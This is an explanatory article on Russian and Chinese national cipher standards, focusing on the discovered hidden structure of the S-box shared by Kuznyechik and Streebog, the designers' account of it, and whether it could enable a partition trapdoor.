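# Russian and Chinese national cipher standards and the problem of cryptography that rival states can both trust

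## What are national cipher standards, and why do states write their own?

A national cipher standard is a cryptographic algorithm that a state specifies in an official document and requires or encourages its own institutions to use. Most states don't write their own. They adopt algorithms from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), above all the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which two Belgian cryptographers designed and NIST selected in 2000 after an open international contest. Russia and China have their own families of algorithms. Anyone can read the specifications and write software from them, but other governments often suspect that the agencies behind these algorithms built in a backdoor, and Russia and China suspect the same of American algorithms.

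The suspicion becomes a practical problem when rival states have to rely on the same cryptography. Under an agreement to limit AI, for example, inspectors would need to check records, and both sides would need to believe that nobody could forge those records or secretly read them.

### Ciphers, hash functions and signatures

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of fixed size under a secret key, and whoever holds the key can reverse the process. Russia's Kuznyechik ("grasshopper") is a convenient specimen because its description is so short. Dolmatov (2016), in *GOST R 34.12-2015*, an English rendering of the Russian standard, gives a block of 128 bits (16 bytes) and a key of 256 bits, from which the cipher computes ten round keys. One round has three steps:

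1. X combines the block with a round key by exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they agree.
2. S replaces each of the 16 bytes with another byte, according to a fixed table.
3. L mixes the 16 bytes so that every byte of the result depends on all of them.

Encryption runs nine such rounds and then adds the tenth round key with one last X.

The table in step S is called the S-box. In Kuznyechik it has 256 entries: 0 becomes 252, 1 becomes 238, and so on up to 255, which becomes 182. Step S is the only non-linear step. X and L are linear, and a chain of linear operations is itself linear, so without the S-box an attacker who knew the contents of a single encrypted block could work out how to decrypt all the others. Designers therefore choose S-boxes carefully and usually explain how they chose them. The Russian standard only lists the numbers,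 and outsiders later found structure in them that the designers had not mentioned.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, without using a key. Russia's Streebog produces fingerprints of 256 or 512 bits. *GOST R 34.11-2012* (Dolmatov and Degtyarev, 2013) defines the attacks such a function has to withstand: finding an input that gives a chosen fingerprint (a preimage attack), finding a second input with the same fingerprint as a given one, and finding any two inputs that share a fingerprint (a collision attack). Streebog cuts the message into 512-bit pieces and mixes them one by one into a running 512-bit value, using a function much like a twelve-round block cipher. It then mixes in the length of the message and the sum of all the pieces. For the 256-bit fingerprint, it begins from a different starting value and keeps half of the result. Streebog's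 S-box is the same table of 256 numbers that Kuznyechik uses, so any doubt about the table applies to both algorithms.

Digital signatures need different mathematics, because everyone must be able to check a signature but only the signer should be able to make it. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime, together with a rule for "adding" two points to get a third. The signer picks a secret number d and publishes the point Q = dP, the sum of d copies of a fixed public point P. Computing Q from d is quick, but recovering d from Q is the discrete-logarithm problem. Nobody has published a practical way to solve it on ordinary computers at these sizes, though a large quantum computer would solve it.

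In the Russian scheme, set out in Dolmatov and Degtyarev's (2013) translation of *GOST R 34.10-2012*, the signer hashes the message to a number e, chooses a fresh secret random number k, and takes r from the x-coordinate of the point kP. The signer then computes s = rd + ke modulo q, where q is the number of points that P generates. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who has the message, the signature and Q can reconstruct kP and check whether its x-coordinate gives r. The standard does not specify how users generate their keys or who picks the curve, and either choice can go wrong by accident or through sabotage.

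### What counts as a break

Every algorithm has a generic attack that would work against any design of the same size. For a cipher with a 256-bit key, this means trying up to 2²⁵⁶ keys. For a hash function with an n-bit fingerprint, finding a preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts, but finding a collision takes only about 2ⁿᐟ² because any matching pair will do. On a curve with roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, the best general method for finding d takes around 2¹²⁸ steps.

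Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack that takes less computation than the generic one. An attack that recovered a 256-bit key in 2²⁰⁰ steps would count as a break even though no one could ever carry it out. It would still matter because it would show that the algorithm is weaker than its designers claimed, and because attacks tend to improve with time.

Most published attacks work only on a weakened version of a cipher with fewer rounds, for example five of Kuznyechik's nine. The remaining rounds are the cipher's security margin, and cryptographers watch whether that margin shrinks over the years.

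An accidental weakness in an algorithm is a flaw that anyone may discover, including enemies of the state that standardised it, so a government that adopts a weak algorithm endangers itself. A trapdoor is a deliberate weakness that only those who know of it can use. The algorithm looks sound to everyone else, so a clean record of public analysis is weaker evidence against a trapdoor than against an honest mistake. Undisclosed structure is a mathematical pattern that the designers did not publish. It isn't necessarily a weakness or a trapdoor, and may be harmless or a shortcut for hardware engineers, but it makes people wonder what else the designers left out.

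### The two families

| Algorithm | Purpose | Year of standard | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | | | |
| GOST 28147-89, now Magma | block cipher | 1989; revised 2015 | 64-bit block, 256-bit key |
| Kuznyechik | block cipher | 2015 | 128-bit block, 256-bit key |
| Streebog (GOST R 34.11-2012) | hash function | 2012 | 256- or 512-bit fingerprint |
| GOST R 34.10-2012 | elliptic-curve signature | 2012 | 512- or 1024-bit signature |
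| **China** | | | |
| ZUC | stream cipher | 2012 | 128-bit key |
| SM4 | block cipher | 2012 | 128-bit block, 128-bit key |
| SM2 | elliptic-curve signature, key exchange, encryption | 2012 | 256-bit curve, 512-bit signature |
| SM3 | hash function | 2012 | 256-bit fingerprint |
| SM9 | identity-based signature, key exchange, encryption | 2016 | 256-bit curve |

The years given for the Chinese algorithms are those of their first industry standards. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) lists these alongside later national and international standards. The four older algorithms became national standards in 2016, and SM9 became one in 2020.

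ZUC is a stream cipher. It produces a long run of key-dependent bits, which the sender combines with the data by exclusive-or. SM9 lets a person's name or e-mail address serve as the public key, so users do not need to exchange certificates. However, a central office computes everyone's private key and could therefore read anyone's messages or forge their signatures.

Magma is the Soviet cipher of 1989 with small changes. It splits each block into two 32-bit halves and runs 32 rounds. In each round it adds a piece of the key to one half, passes the sum through eight small S-boxes, rotates the result by 11 bits and combines it with the other half. The key schedule is simple. The cipher cuts the 256-bit key into eight pieces and uses them three times in order and once in reverse. As Dolmatov and Baryshkov (2020) explain in *GOST R 34.12-2015*, the revision settled on a single set of S-boxes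 and changed the order in which the cipher reads the bytes of key and data. It kept the 64-bit block, so two encrypted blocks will probably match after about 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, under one key, and such matches leak information. Kuznyechik's longer block avoids this problem for any realistic amount of traffic.

### Who writes and approves them

An intelligence service, the Federal Security Service (FSB), writes Russia's cipher standards. Its Center for Information Protection and Special Communications developed the two current block ciphers, the hash function and the signature scheme, with the participation of the company InfoTeCS. The Federal Agency on Technical Regulating and Metrology, the civilian standards body, approved the hash function and signature scheme by decree in August 2012 and the ciphers in June 2015. Technical Committee 26 (TC 26), the Russian standardisation committee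 for cryptography, handles the details that let products work together, including the parameter set that supplies Magma's S-boxes. Since January 2013 developers have had to use the new hash function and signature scheme in any new system they submit for certification. In *RFC 7091*, a commentary on the signature standard, the French engineer Bortzmeyer (2013) adds that Russian public services must use the scheme.

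China has a more elaborate legal structure. The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) sorts cryptography into three classes. "Core" cryptography protects state secrets up to top secret, the highest grade, and "common" cryptography protects those up to the secret grade. Core and common cryptography are themselves state secrets. "Commercial" cryptography protects information that is not a state secret, whoever holds it, including data on a ministry's unclassified network or a bank's. All five Chinese algorithms in the table are commercial.

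This difference affects how much a government's use of its own algorithms should reassure outsiders. The Russian standard sets no limit on how secret the protected information may be. If Russian agencies do rely on Kuznyechik for their most sensitive traffic, they would run a serious risk by planting a flaw that others might find. SM4 is less reassuring because Chinese law requires state secrets to be protected with algorithms that foreigners never see.

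The agency in charge is the State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局). NPC Observer's legislative tracking page, *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists it as the law's principal drafter. It shares responsibility for organising standards with the general standards authority, and decides which algorithms may protect the systems that Chinese law requires to use cryptography. Under its *Service Guide for the Review of Commercial Cryptography Technology*, applicants submit a description, a self-assessment of security and working code. The technology must be secure, suitable and new in some respect compared with existing technology of its kind, and it must pass testing and review by an expert panel. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards drafts, revises and tests standards and serves as their secretariat. Since February 2025 it has also run NGCC, the open call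 for a new generation of algorithms.

### Why not simply borrow?

States normally borrow their cipher standards from other countries. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* surveys the algorithms that governments are considering to protect against quantum computers. It is published by the GSMA, the mobile-phone industry's association, and has entries up to February 2026. Most governments with a stated preference follow NIST or are watching it, sometimes with additions of their own. China, South Korea and Malaysia are pursuing national algorithms, and the survey has no entry for Russia. So a state needs some reason to write its own standards, and Russia and China seem to have several.

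One reason is sovereignty: a state wants the final say over what protects its communications. Article 4 of China's Cryptography Law places all cryptography work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography* (2023) promise state support for "independent innovation". The Soviet Union standardised its own cipher in 1989, and its government would probably not have run its networks on an American one.

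Industrial policy is another reason states write their own ciphers. The Chinese law commits the state to promoting a domestic cryptography industry and taking part in international standards work, including converting Chinese standards into foreign ones and vice versa. China requires import licences for some encryption products that bear on national security, but exempts mass-market consumer goods. Certification rules presumably help the Chinese firms that already build SM algorithms into their products. The law also requires officials to treat foreign-invested companies equally, and Article 31, on commercial cryptography, bars them from demanding source code. Foreign firms might reasonably ask how far these promises hold in practice.

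States also write their own standards to control which cryptography is used at home. When the State Council revised its regulations in 2023, China Law & Practice's *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* (2023) still found it unclear whether Chinese algorithms would become compulsory in some cases. The State Cryptography Administration's *Provisions on the Use of Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025), issued with the internet regulator and the police ministry, took effect on 1 August 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure may now use only algorithms that have passed the Administration's review. Operators who refuse to comply, or whose case is otherwise serious, face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the managers directly responsible face fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The provisions do not exclude foreign algorithms by name, but these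 also need the Administration's approval.

The motive that gets the most attention abroad is fear of foreign tampering. The standard example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing the random numbers from which software makes secret keys, which the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2006. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew a certain number linking them could predict its output. In September 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, the New York Times reported that the NSA had built a back door into the method (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013). The following April, NIST dropped it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence (NIST, 2014). Experts whom NIST commissioned to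 investigate concluded that it had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically (Physics World, *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*, 2014).

The affair cannot explain why Russia and China started writing standards, since most of the algorithms in the table are older than the leak. Suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG was also older, though, and the leak gave every government with its own cipher a very good argument for keeping it. That argument does not help a foreigner decide whether to trust Kuznyechik. An intelligence service wrote that algorithm too, and both specifications contain numbers whose origin the designers did not explain, namely two curve points in the American one and a 256-entry S-box in the Russian one.

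## What structure was found in the Russian S-box?

Kuznyechik and Streebog share an S-box, which cryptographers call π. It maps each of the 256 possible bytes to a distinct byte, so it is a permutation. Kuznyechik applies π in step S of every round. Streebog arranges its 512-bit internal state as an eight-by-eight square of bytes. In each round, it applies π to all 64 bytes, swaps rows with columns, and mixes each row with a linear step.

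Dolmatov's English version of the Russian standard only lists π's entries, whereas the designers of AES published five criteria for their S-box. They chose inversion in a finite field, which already met three of the criteria, and added a further step because inversion alone has a simple algebraic description that an attacker might exploit. They also told readers who suspected a trapdoor that they could swap in a different S-box. In *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, the French cryptographer Perrin (2019) used this as his example of how designers should explain such a choice.

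Between 2015 and 2019, Perrin worked backwards from the S-box's 256 numbers to a three-line formula. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, his colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, worked with him on the early part.

### Lines in a picture

Cryptographers routinely check an S-box with a linear approximation table. The table has 256 rows, one for each choice of input bits, and 256 columns, one for each choice of output bits. To compute an entry, they combine the chosen input and output bits by exclusive-or for each of the 256 possible inputs, count how often the result is 0, and subtract 128. The result should be 0 about half the time, so a large entry, positive or negative, means that the chosen output bits can be partly predicted from the chosen input bits, which helps an attacker.

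The columns of a random permutation's table should be unrelated, but when the three cryptographers turned π's table into an image, they saw lines running down it. *Exponential S-Boxes* (Perrin and Udovenko, 2016) later showed that fifteen columns each contain exactly 16 zeros and that all their other entries lie between 4 and 12 in absolute value. Elsewhere in the table, entries go as high as 28.

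The fifteen odd choices of output bits also fit together. If we add the choice of no bits at all, then combining any two of the sixteen by exclusive-or gives another of the sixteen. A linear change of coordinates can therefore gather the oddity into four bits of the output. With such a change at both ends, the team could treat π as an operation on two 4-bit halves and study the halves separately. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015), in *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, announced the result without explaining how they had found it, and they described the method at a conference the following year. In their version, a byte goes through four steps:

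1. A linear map rearranges the byte and splits it into two halves, l and r.
2. If r is 0, a small table ν₀ replaces l with a new value. Otherwise l is first divided by r, and a different table, ν₁, replaces the quotient.
3. The new l goes through a table φ, which never gives 0. Multiply r by the result, and put the product through a last table, σ.
4. A second linear map joins the two halves into the output byte.

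The division and multiplication take place in a finite field with 16 elements, where adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing elements gives another element of the field. The layout resembles Magma's, in which the two halves of a block take turns changing each other, but it uses multiplication where Magma uses exclusive-or.

Knowing the structure lets chip designers implement π with a much smaller and faster circuit. In *Reverse-Engineering GOST's S-Box*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015) compared a naive circuit with one based on the structure, which reduced the area from 3,890 to 1,530 square micrometres and the delay from 363 to 46 nanoseconds.

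The structure was still strange. Nobody could say where the small tables came from, and one of them, ν₁, is so poor by normal standards that a designer free to choose would hardly have chosen it. Designers want the difference between two outputs to be unpredictable, but whenever two inputs to ν₁ differ by 9 (in the exclusive-or sense), the outputs differ by 2.

### A logarithm in disguise

The next clue came from Belarus, whose standard block cipher, BelT, also has an S-box that its standard lists without explanation. Perrin and Udovenko set out to reverse-engineer it and later learned that its designers had already described it in a Belarusian journal. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, Agievich (2019), one of the designers, dates the announcement to 2002 and explains why his team preferred exponentiation to inversion, which AES uses. Inversion scores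 better on the usual measures, but quadratic equations are enough to describe it, and attackers may be able to use them.

An exponential S-box works in a finite field with 256 elements, one for each byte. The designer picks an element λ whose powers include every nonzero byte, and maps the number x to λˣ. Zero is not a power of λ, so the designer has to insert it separately, at position 10 in BelT. BelT's S-box then applies a linear map to the result.

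The linear approximation table of BelT's S-box, which is built from an exponential, has unusually uniform rows, while π's table has unusually uniform columns. Inverting a permutation swaps the rows and columns of its table, so Perrin and Udovenko suspected that the inverse of π was a disguised exponential, which would make π a disguised logarithm.

To test the idea, they used the fact that adding c to the exponent of λ multiplies the result by λᶜ. If a linear map disguised the exponential, this addition might become an exclusive-or with some constant. They tried every constant, and four stood out: 12, 26, 24 and 30 in hexadecimal. For all but 16 of the 256 inputs, combining the input of π's inverse with one of these constants multiplied or divided the output by a fixed power (1, 2, 4 or 8) of the same element.

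Perrin and Udovenko then removed the exponential and looked only at the exponents. After undoing the linear map and sorting the rows, they had a table of 16 rows of 16 numbers, with a pattern that a random permutation would almost certainly not have. One row ran from 1 to 16, the next from 18 to 33, then 35 to 50, and so on up to 254. The remaining row contained the numbers missing from these runs, which were 0 and the multiples of 17.

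Perrin and Udovenko used this table to derive two new ways of computing π. Both methods take a logarithm, do some arithmetic on the two halves of the result, and finish with one 4-bit table and one linear map. The methods have fewer unexplained parts than the 2015 version, but the arithmetic in the middle looked clumsy and had no obvious purpose. Perrin and Udovenko also noticed that their 4-bit table was equivalent, up to linear changes and constants, to one in Russia's previous hash function, from 1994. They gave this little weight because there are only 302 equivalence classes of 4-bit tables, so the match could be a coincidence.

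By then they had several correct ways to generate the same 256 numbers, but no designer would plausibly have started from any of them. They guessed that all these methods were side effects of a simpler "master decomposition", which they said they had not found.

### TKlog

Perrin found the structure by following certain sets of 16 bytes through the decomposition of 2015. For each set, 15 of the 16 outputs were in a shifted copy of one particular set, which he recognised as a smaller field inside the field of 256 elements. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) presents a simplified form of the structure, which he named TKlog after TK-26, the Russian name of Technical Committee 26.

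The formula treats a byte as a polynomial with eight coefficients, each 0 or 1. Adding two bytes is exclusive-or, written ⊕. Multiplying them means multiplying the polynomials and keeping the remainder after division by X⁸ + X⁴ + X³ + X² + 1. Let α be the polynomial X, which is the byte 02. The powers α¹ to α²⁵⁵ are the 255 nonzero bytes, and α²⁵⁵ is 1. Every seventeenth power (α¹⁷, α³⁴, up to α²⁵⁵), together with 0, forms a smaller field of 16 elements, called the subfield.

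Any nonzero byte outside the subfield is αⁱ⁺¹⁷ʲ for exactly one i from 1 to 16 and one j from 0 to 14. The whole of π is then:

- π(0) = κ(0)
- π(α¹⁷ʲ) = κ(16 − j), for j from 1 to 15
- π(αⁱ⁺¹⁷ʲ) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ (α¹⁷)ˢ⁽ʲ⁾, for i from 1 to 16 and j from 0 to 14

The subtractions are ordinary ones. The function κ turns a number from 0 to 15 into a byte. Start with the byte FC and write the number as a sum of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Then combine FC by exclusive-or with 12 if the sum includes 1, with 26 if it includes 2, with 24 if it includes 4 and with 30 if it includes 8. These are the four constants from the 2016 paper. The function s shuffles the numbers from 0 to 14:

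| j | s(j) | j | s(j) | j | s(j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Anyone can check the formula against the standard. The first entry is π(0) = κ(0) = FC, or 252 in decimal. Three more take a line or two each:

- **Input 1.** This is α²⁵⁵, and 255 = 17 × 15, so j = 15 and the second line applies. π(1) = κ(1) = FC ⊕ 12 = EE, which is 238.
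- **Input 2.** This is α¹, so i = 1 and j = 0. κ(15) uses all four constants: FC ⊕ 12 ⊕ 26 ⊕ 24 ⊕ 30 = DC. Since s(0) = 0, the other term is (α¹⁷)⁰ = 01. π(2) = DC ⊕ 01 = DD, which is 221.
- **Input 255.** This is α¹⁷⁵, and 175 = 5 + 17 × 10, so i = 5 and j = 10. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, κ(11) = FC ⊕ 30 ⊕ 26 ⊕ 12 = F8. From the table s(10) = 2, and (α¹⁷)² = α³⁴ = 4E. π(255) = F8 ⊕ 4E = B6, which is 182.

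All four values match the published table, as do the other 252, so the formula is not in dispute, even if the designers' intentions are.

The TKlog structure also explains the earlier discoveries. Perrin proved that every TKlog permutation has a decomposition like the one found in 2015 and produces the telltale lines in the linear approximation table. Before this proof, the team had thought it was lucky that π's parts happened to combine in a way that made the lines visible.

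The formula also shows a property of π that was not visible in the older decompositions. Multiplying the 15 nonzero elements of the subfield by αⁱ gives a multiplicative coset. There are 17 of these, counting the original 15 elements as one, and together they cover all the nonzero bytes without overlap. Adding a constant to each of the same 15 elements gives what Perrin calls an additive coset. For every i from 1 to 16, π maps the multiplicative coset of αⁱ exactly onto the additive coset with the constant κ(16 − i). It maps the subfield itself to the 16 values of κ.

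For example, the bytes 02 and 2D are α¹ and α¹⁸, so both have i = 1. Their outputs are DD = DC ⊕ 01 and 01 = DC ⊕ DD, and both 01 and DD belong to the subfield.

The third line of the formula is even more regular than this property requires. The number i affects only the first term and j affects only the second, so π shuffles the elements of all sixteen cosets in the same way instead of using a different shuffle for each. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, call the structure unlike anything else in the literature. No published attack exploits it, and *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) rules out one type of attack based on it.

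### Could it be chance?

A permutation of 256 bytes can have a pattern by chance, so Perrin counted the permutations of the TKlog type to gauge how likely that was here. There are 16 suitable polynomials for the field, about 2³⁰ choices for the four constants in κ, 2⁸ for the starting byte and 15! (about 1.3 trillion) for the shuffle s. Multiplying these gives about 2⁸³ permutations, out of 256!, or about 2¹⁶⁸⁴, possible permutations of 256 bytes.

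A permutation drawn at random would therefore be a TKlog with probability about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹. Perrin and Bonnetain compare this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row. A cryptographer may find it more useful to compare TKlogs with affine permutations, which are linear apart from a constant and useless as S-boxes. There are about 2⁷⁰ affine permutations, and only a few thousand times as many TKlogs. Nobody would believe a designer who presented an affine permutation and said that it had come out of a random generator.

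A serious objection to this calculation is that Perrin defined the family after he had seen π. Any permutation looks extremely unlikely if we can define a small family around it afterwards, and there may be many other patterns that would have impressed him just as much. In a meeting report of the ISO/IEC working group on cryptography, which writes international cipher standards, the Belgian expert Tomer Ashur called the paper remarkable but thought the probability could be higher. Perrin accepts the general point. In his slides *ISO Update* (Perrin, 2020), he warns against measuring an S-box by a property tailored to it, since anyone could "prove" any table suspicious that way.

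He needed a measure of structure that did not depend on π, and program length provides one. A typical random permutation has no short description, so writing it down means listing its entries, which takes about 1,684 bits even in the most compact encoding. If a much shorter program prints the table, the table has structure, whatever its kind.

Perrin posted the challenge on a website where programmers compete to write the shortest code for a task. The program on his slides is written in C and has 165 characters, or 1,155 bits at 7 bits per character. There are fewer than 2¹¹⁵⁶ bit strings of that length or shorter, and each computes at most one permutation when run as a program. So at most 2¹¹⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁶⁸⁴ permutations can have such a short program, a share of about 2⁻⁵²⁸. The true share must be far smaller, because nearly all of those strings are not valid C programs.

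This figure is much larger than 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹ but more convincing, because it covers every pattern that a short C program can express, including those nobody has thought of. It therefore rules out the objection that Perrin chose his pattern afterwards. Saarinen (2021), in *GOSTBOX*, later generated the table with a DOS program of only 95 bytes, or 760 bits. By the same count, the share is then at most 2⁻⁹²³.

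According to Perrin, the Russian side replied that the short program showed something about C and nothing about π. He dismissed this in a few words. The choice of language does matter, since one could invent a language in which a single letter prints π. But C is decades older than the S-box and has no built-in arithmetic for finite fields, so the program has to spell that out. Saarinen's program, which is in machine code, leads to the same conclusion.

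So π did not come from a uniform random draw. The argument can't show that the designers wrote down the TKlog formula itself, although its simplicity makes that likely. It also doesn't show why they would have wanted such a structure.

### The designers' account

The designers have consistently said that they found the S-box by random search. According to Perrin, Vasily Shishkin explained the approach at a Russian conference in 2013. Tables found by random search score a little worse on the standard measures than those built from the best formulas, but they "do not have a pronounced analytical structure" for an attacker to use. The cryptographer Dunkelman recalls the Russian delegation saying again, at a standards meeting in Berlin in November 2017, that the designers had drawn S-boxes at random until they found a good one.

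The fullest statement is a memo to ISO's cryptography group of September 2018. Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, write that π dates from 2007, that the designers made it for Streebog, and that they obtained it by pseudo-random search. They list what the search looked for:

- A given difference between two inputs should lead to any particular difference between the outputs as rarely as possible. For π, the worst case is 8 inputs out of 256.
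- Combinations of output bits should follow combinations of input bits as little as possible. This is the largest entry in the linear approximation table, 28 for π.
- The algebraic degree of π and of its inverse should be as high as possible, which is 7.
- As few equations of degree 2 or 3 as possible should link input bits to output bits. π has none of degree 2 and 441 of degree 3.
- No byte should map to itself.

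They continue, "No secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box." They add that any transformation, including AES's S-box, has many representations, and they praise the 2015 decomposition as a scientific breakthrough that makes the cipher more flexible to implement.

Perrin's TKlog paper came out a few months after the memo, so the memo could not have been a reply to his count, though it may still contain an answer to it.

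The remark about representations is true, but it doesn't explain why π has a very short one. Every permutation has countless representations, and for almost all permutations, all of them are long. AES's S-box also has a short description, but its designers started from that description, published it, and never said that the table was random.

The criteria could in principle explain more if good S-boxes tend to be structured, because filtering random tables for quality would then produce a structured one. Perrin reports that the Russian side later argued this. But the filter would have to be extremely selective. A very generous assumption is that only one permutation in 2²⁰⁰ meets every criterion in the memo. Even then, the permutations with a C program as short as π's would make up at most 2⁻³²⁸ of those that pass, if they all passed. Some of the criteria hardly filter at all. For instance,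 a count of the possible terms shows that 441 is the smallest number of cubic equations any 8-bit permutation can have.

π's resistance to attacks based on differences also fits badly with the memo. *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) introduces a scale for how unusual an S-box is, on which a property with an anomaly of a should turn up about once in 2ᵃ random S-boxes. π's resistance to these attacks has an anomaly of 80.6. That score depends on both the worst case, 8 out of 256, and how seldom it occurs. The memo mentions only the worst case, and a random search that checked nothing else would most likely have stopped at a table that reached the value 8 more often than π does.

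The Russian delegation also submitted to ISO a count, reproduced by Perrin, of the structured 8-bit S-boxes in the literature and their variants. The total was about 2¹⁴⁸⁸. The delegation argued that this is "approaching" the number of all 8-bit permutations, so finding structure in a random one is not surprising. But there are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ such permutations, so by the delegation's own figures a random one would belong to one of these families with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁹⁶.

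The designers may have searched at random within the TKlog family, which is one reading of the memo that fits the arithmetic. Perrin generated a million random TKlogs, and none had a better worst case than π on either of the first two criteria. Picking at random among the best of them would give something very like π. The words "pseudo-random search" would then be accurate, but the sentence about secret structure would not. In his question-and-answer page, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin (2020) compares this to a friend who promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, comes back with 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and explains that he rolled dice. The numbers are random and lie in the promised range, but the friend hadn't mentioned that he would choose only from 1 to 6.

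There could be an innocent reason to use such a family. Shishkin said in the same 2013 talk that the S-box should need few operations in hardware, and TKlogs do allow compact circuits. But the designers never published a compact way to compute π, so implementers had to wait for outsiders to find one. Perrin could not think of a good reason for the choice, because a plain logarithm scores better than π on both the difference and the linear measures.

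InfoTeCS, a company that helped design the algorithms, offered another defence. Its representatives told the Russian news site CNews, in a comment Perrin quotes in translation, that the S-boxes of AES and other standards are not purely random either, and that such properties are normal. This is a reasonable point about S-boxes in general, but it is rather different from saying that π came out of a random search.

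The program that generated π could settle the matter, since anyone could run it and see what it searched. At an ISO meeting in Paris in October 2019, Perrin met the man said to have designed the S-box. He maintained that π was random and said he had lost the program.

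## Does that structure make Kuznyechik or Streebog weaker?

No published attack on the full version of either algorithm uses the structure of π. When Perrin announced his TKlog result in February 2019 to the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises internet engineers on cryptography, he wrote that he had no attack but urged caution. A month later, in *New Results on the Russian S-box* (Perrin, 2019), he advised against using the algorithms until their designers had explained the S-box satisfactorily. The best key-recovery attack since built on π's regularity covers two of Kuznyechik's nine rounds.

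Perrin was worried because π resembles one ingredient of a known recipe for trapdoors.

### How to hide a trapdoor in a partition

A partition divides all possible inputs into groups, so that each input belongs to exactly one. If inputs from the same group always produce outputs that share a group, whatever the key, the cipher contains a much smaller cipher that only moves groups around. Someone who knows the groups can attack the small cipher first and then search inside a group, which takes far less computation than attacking everything at once. The cipher can look sound to anyone else, because it may scramble the members of each group as thoroughly as the designer likes.

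As Perrin recounts, Kenneth Paterson used this idea in 1999 to build a trapdoored variant of DES, the American cipher standard of the 1970s, by changing its S-boxes. Arnaud Bannier, Nicolas Bodin and Eric Filiol refined the method in 2016.

For the trapdoor to work, every step of a round has to send groups to groups. Adding the key is the difficult step, because the designer doesn't know which key people will use. Additive cosets solve this problem. For example, combining the 16 bytes from 30 to 3F in hexadecimal with the key byte 5A by exclusive-or gives the 16 bytes from 60 to 6F in a different order, and any other key byte also moves them together. The cipher can therefore use an arbitrarily complicated method to derive its round keys without breaking up the groups.

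Bannier proved in his doctoral thesis that this type of trapdoor also needs an S-box that maps additive cosets to additive cosets. The linear layer must then map the resulting groups of whole blocks to other groups, so that the pattern survives into the next round.

### Why Kuznyechik does not fit the recipe

π meets only half of Bannier's condition. Its outputs fall into additive cosets, but the matching inputs are multiplicative cosets, and adding a key breaks those up. Take the 15 bytes of any one multiplicative coset and combine them with a key byte. For 240 of the 256 possible key bytes, the results lie in 15 different cosets, so the grouping is gone before the block reaches the S-box.

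Kuznyechik's linear layer doesn't repair the damage. Both the linear layer and π multiply bytes in a field with 256 elements, but they use different polynomials, so multiplying the same two bytes can give different answers. Perrin thinks it would make sense if the designers had chosen the linear layer's polynomial so that its multiplication wouldn't match π's.

The mismatch has two exceptions. π sends the 16-element subfield to a shifted copy of another set that is closed under exclusive-or, and it does the same with the multiples of α¹⁶ by subfield elements. Both input sets are also closed under exclusive-or, so they have the shape that Bannier's condition requires. Denis Fomin addresses these exceptions in *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik*. He first proved that if a set of blocks is described byte by byte and returns to itself after some number of rounds, each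 byte must range over an additive coset that π maps to another. He then listed all such cosets by computer and found thousands of smaller pairs in addition to the two pairs with 16 elements.

Finally, he checked what the linear layer does to each candidate. If one input byte takes every value in the subfield, for instance, one output byte does too, but the next takes every value in a set that π does not treat specially. Every candidate failed in at least one position. The proof holds for any round keys, so no choice of key preserves the pattern. It does not cover sets defined by relations between several bytes of the block, or Streebog.

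### Streebog is harder to clear

The Russian standard gives Streebog's linear layer as a 64-by-64 matrix of bits. In 2013 Oleksandr Kazymyrov and Valentyna Kazymyrova showed that it can be written as an eight-by-eight matrix of field elements. Perrin simplified their description and found that the matrix uses the same field as π, defined by the same polynomial.

The two steps therefore fit together in a way that they don't in Kuznyechik. Suppose one byte of a row runs through the 15 nonzero elements of the subfield while the other seven bytes are 0. The matrix multiplies the changing byte by eight constants, so each of the eight output bytes runs through a multiplicative coset, the kind of set that π turns into an additive coset.

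Perrin could not work out how the pattern develops next and left it as an open problem. π's outputs are mostly shifted copies of the subfield, and multiplying a shifted copy by a constant generally does not give a multiplicative coset. All eight bytes of the row are also changing by this point, and the matrix mixes them.

The argument from key addition is also weaker for Streebog, because a hash function has no secret key. The values Streebog uses as round keys come from the running 512-bit value, which anyone can compute, and an attacker who wants a collision can choose the messages. Unknown keys would scatter the cosets in Kuznyechik, but an attacker on Streebog knows what gets added and may be able to influence it. This isn't an attack, and Bannier's theorem concerns ciphers with a secret key, so it doesn't show whether a hash function is weak or secure.

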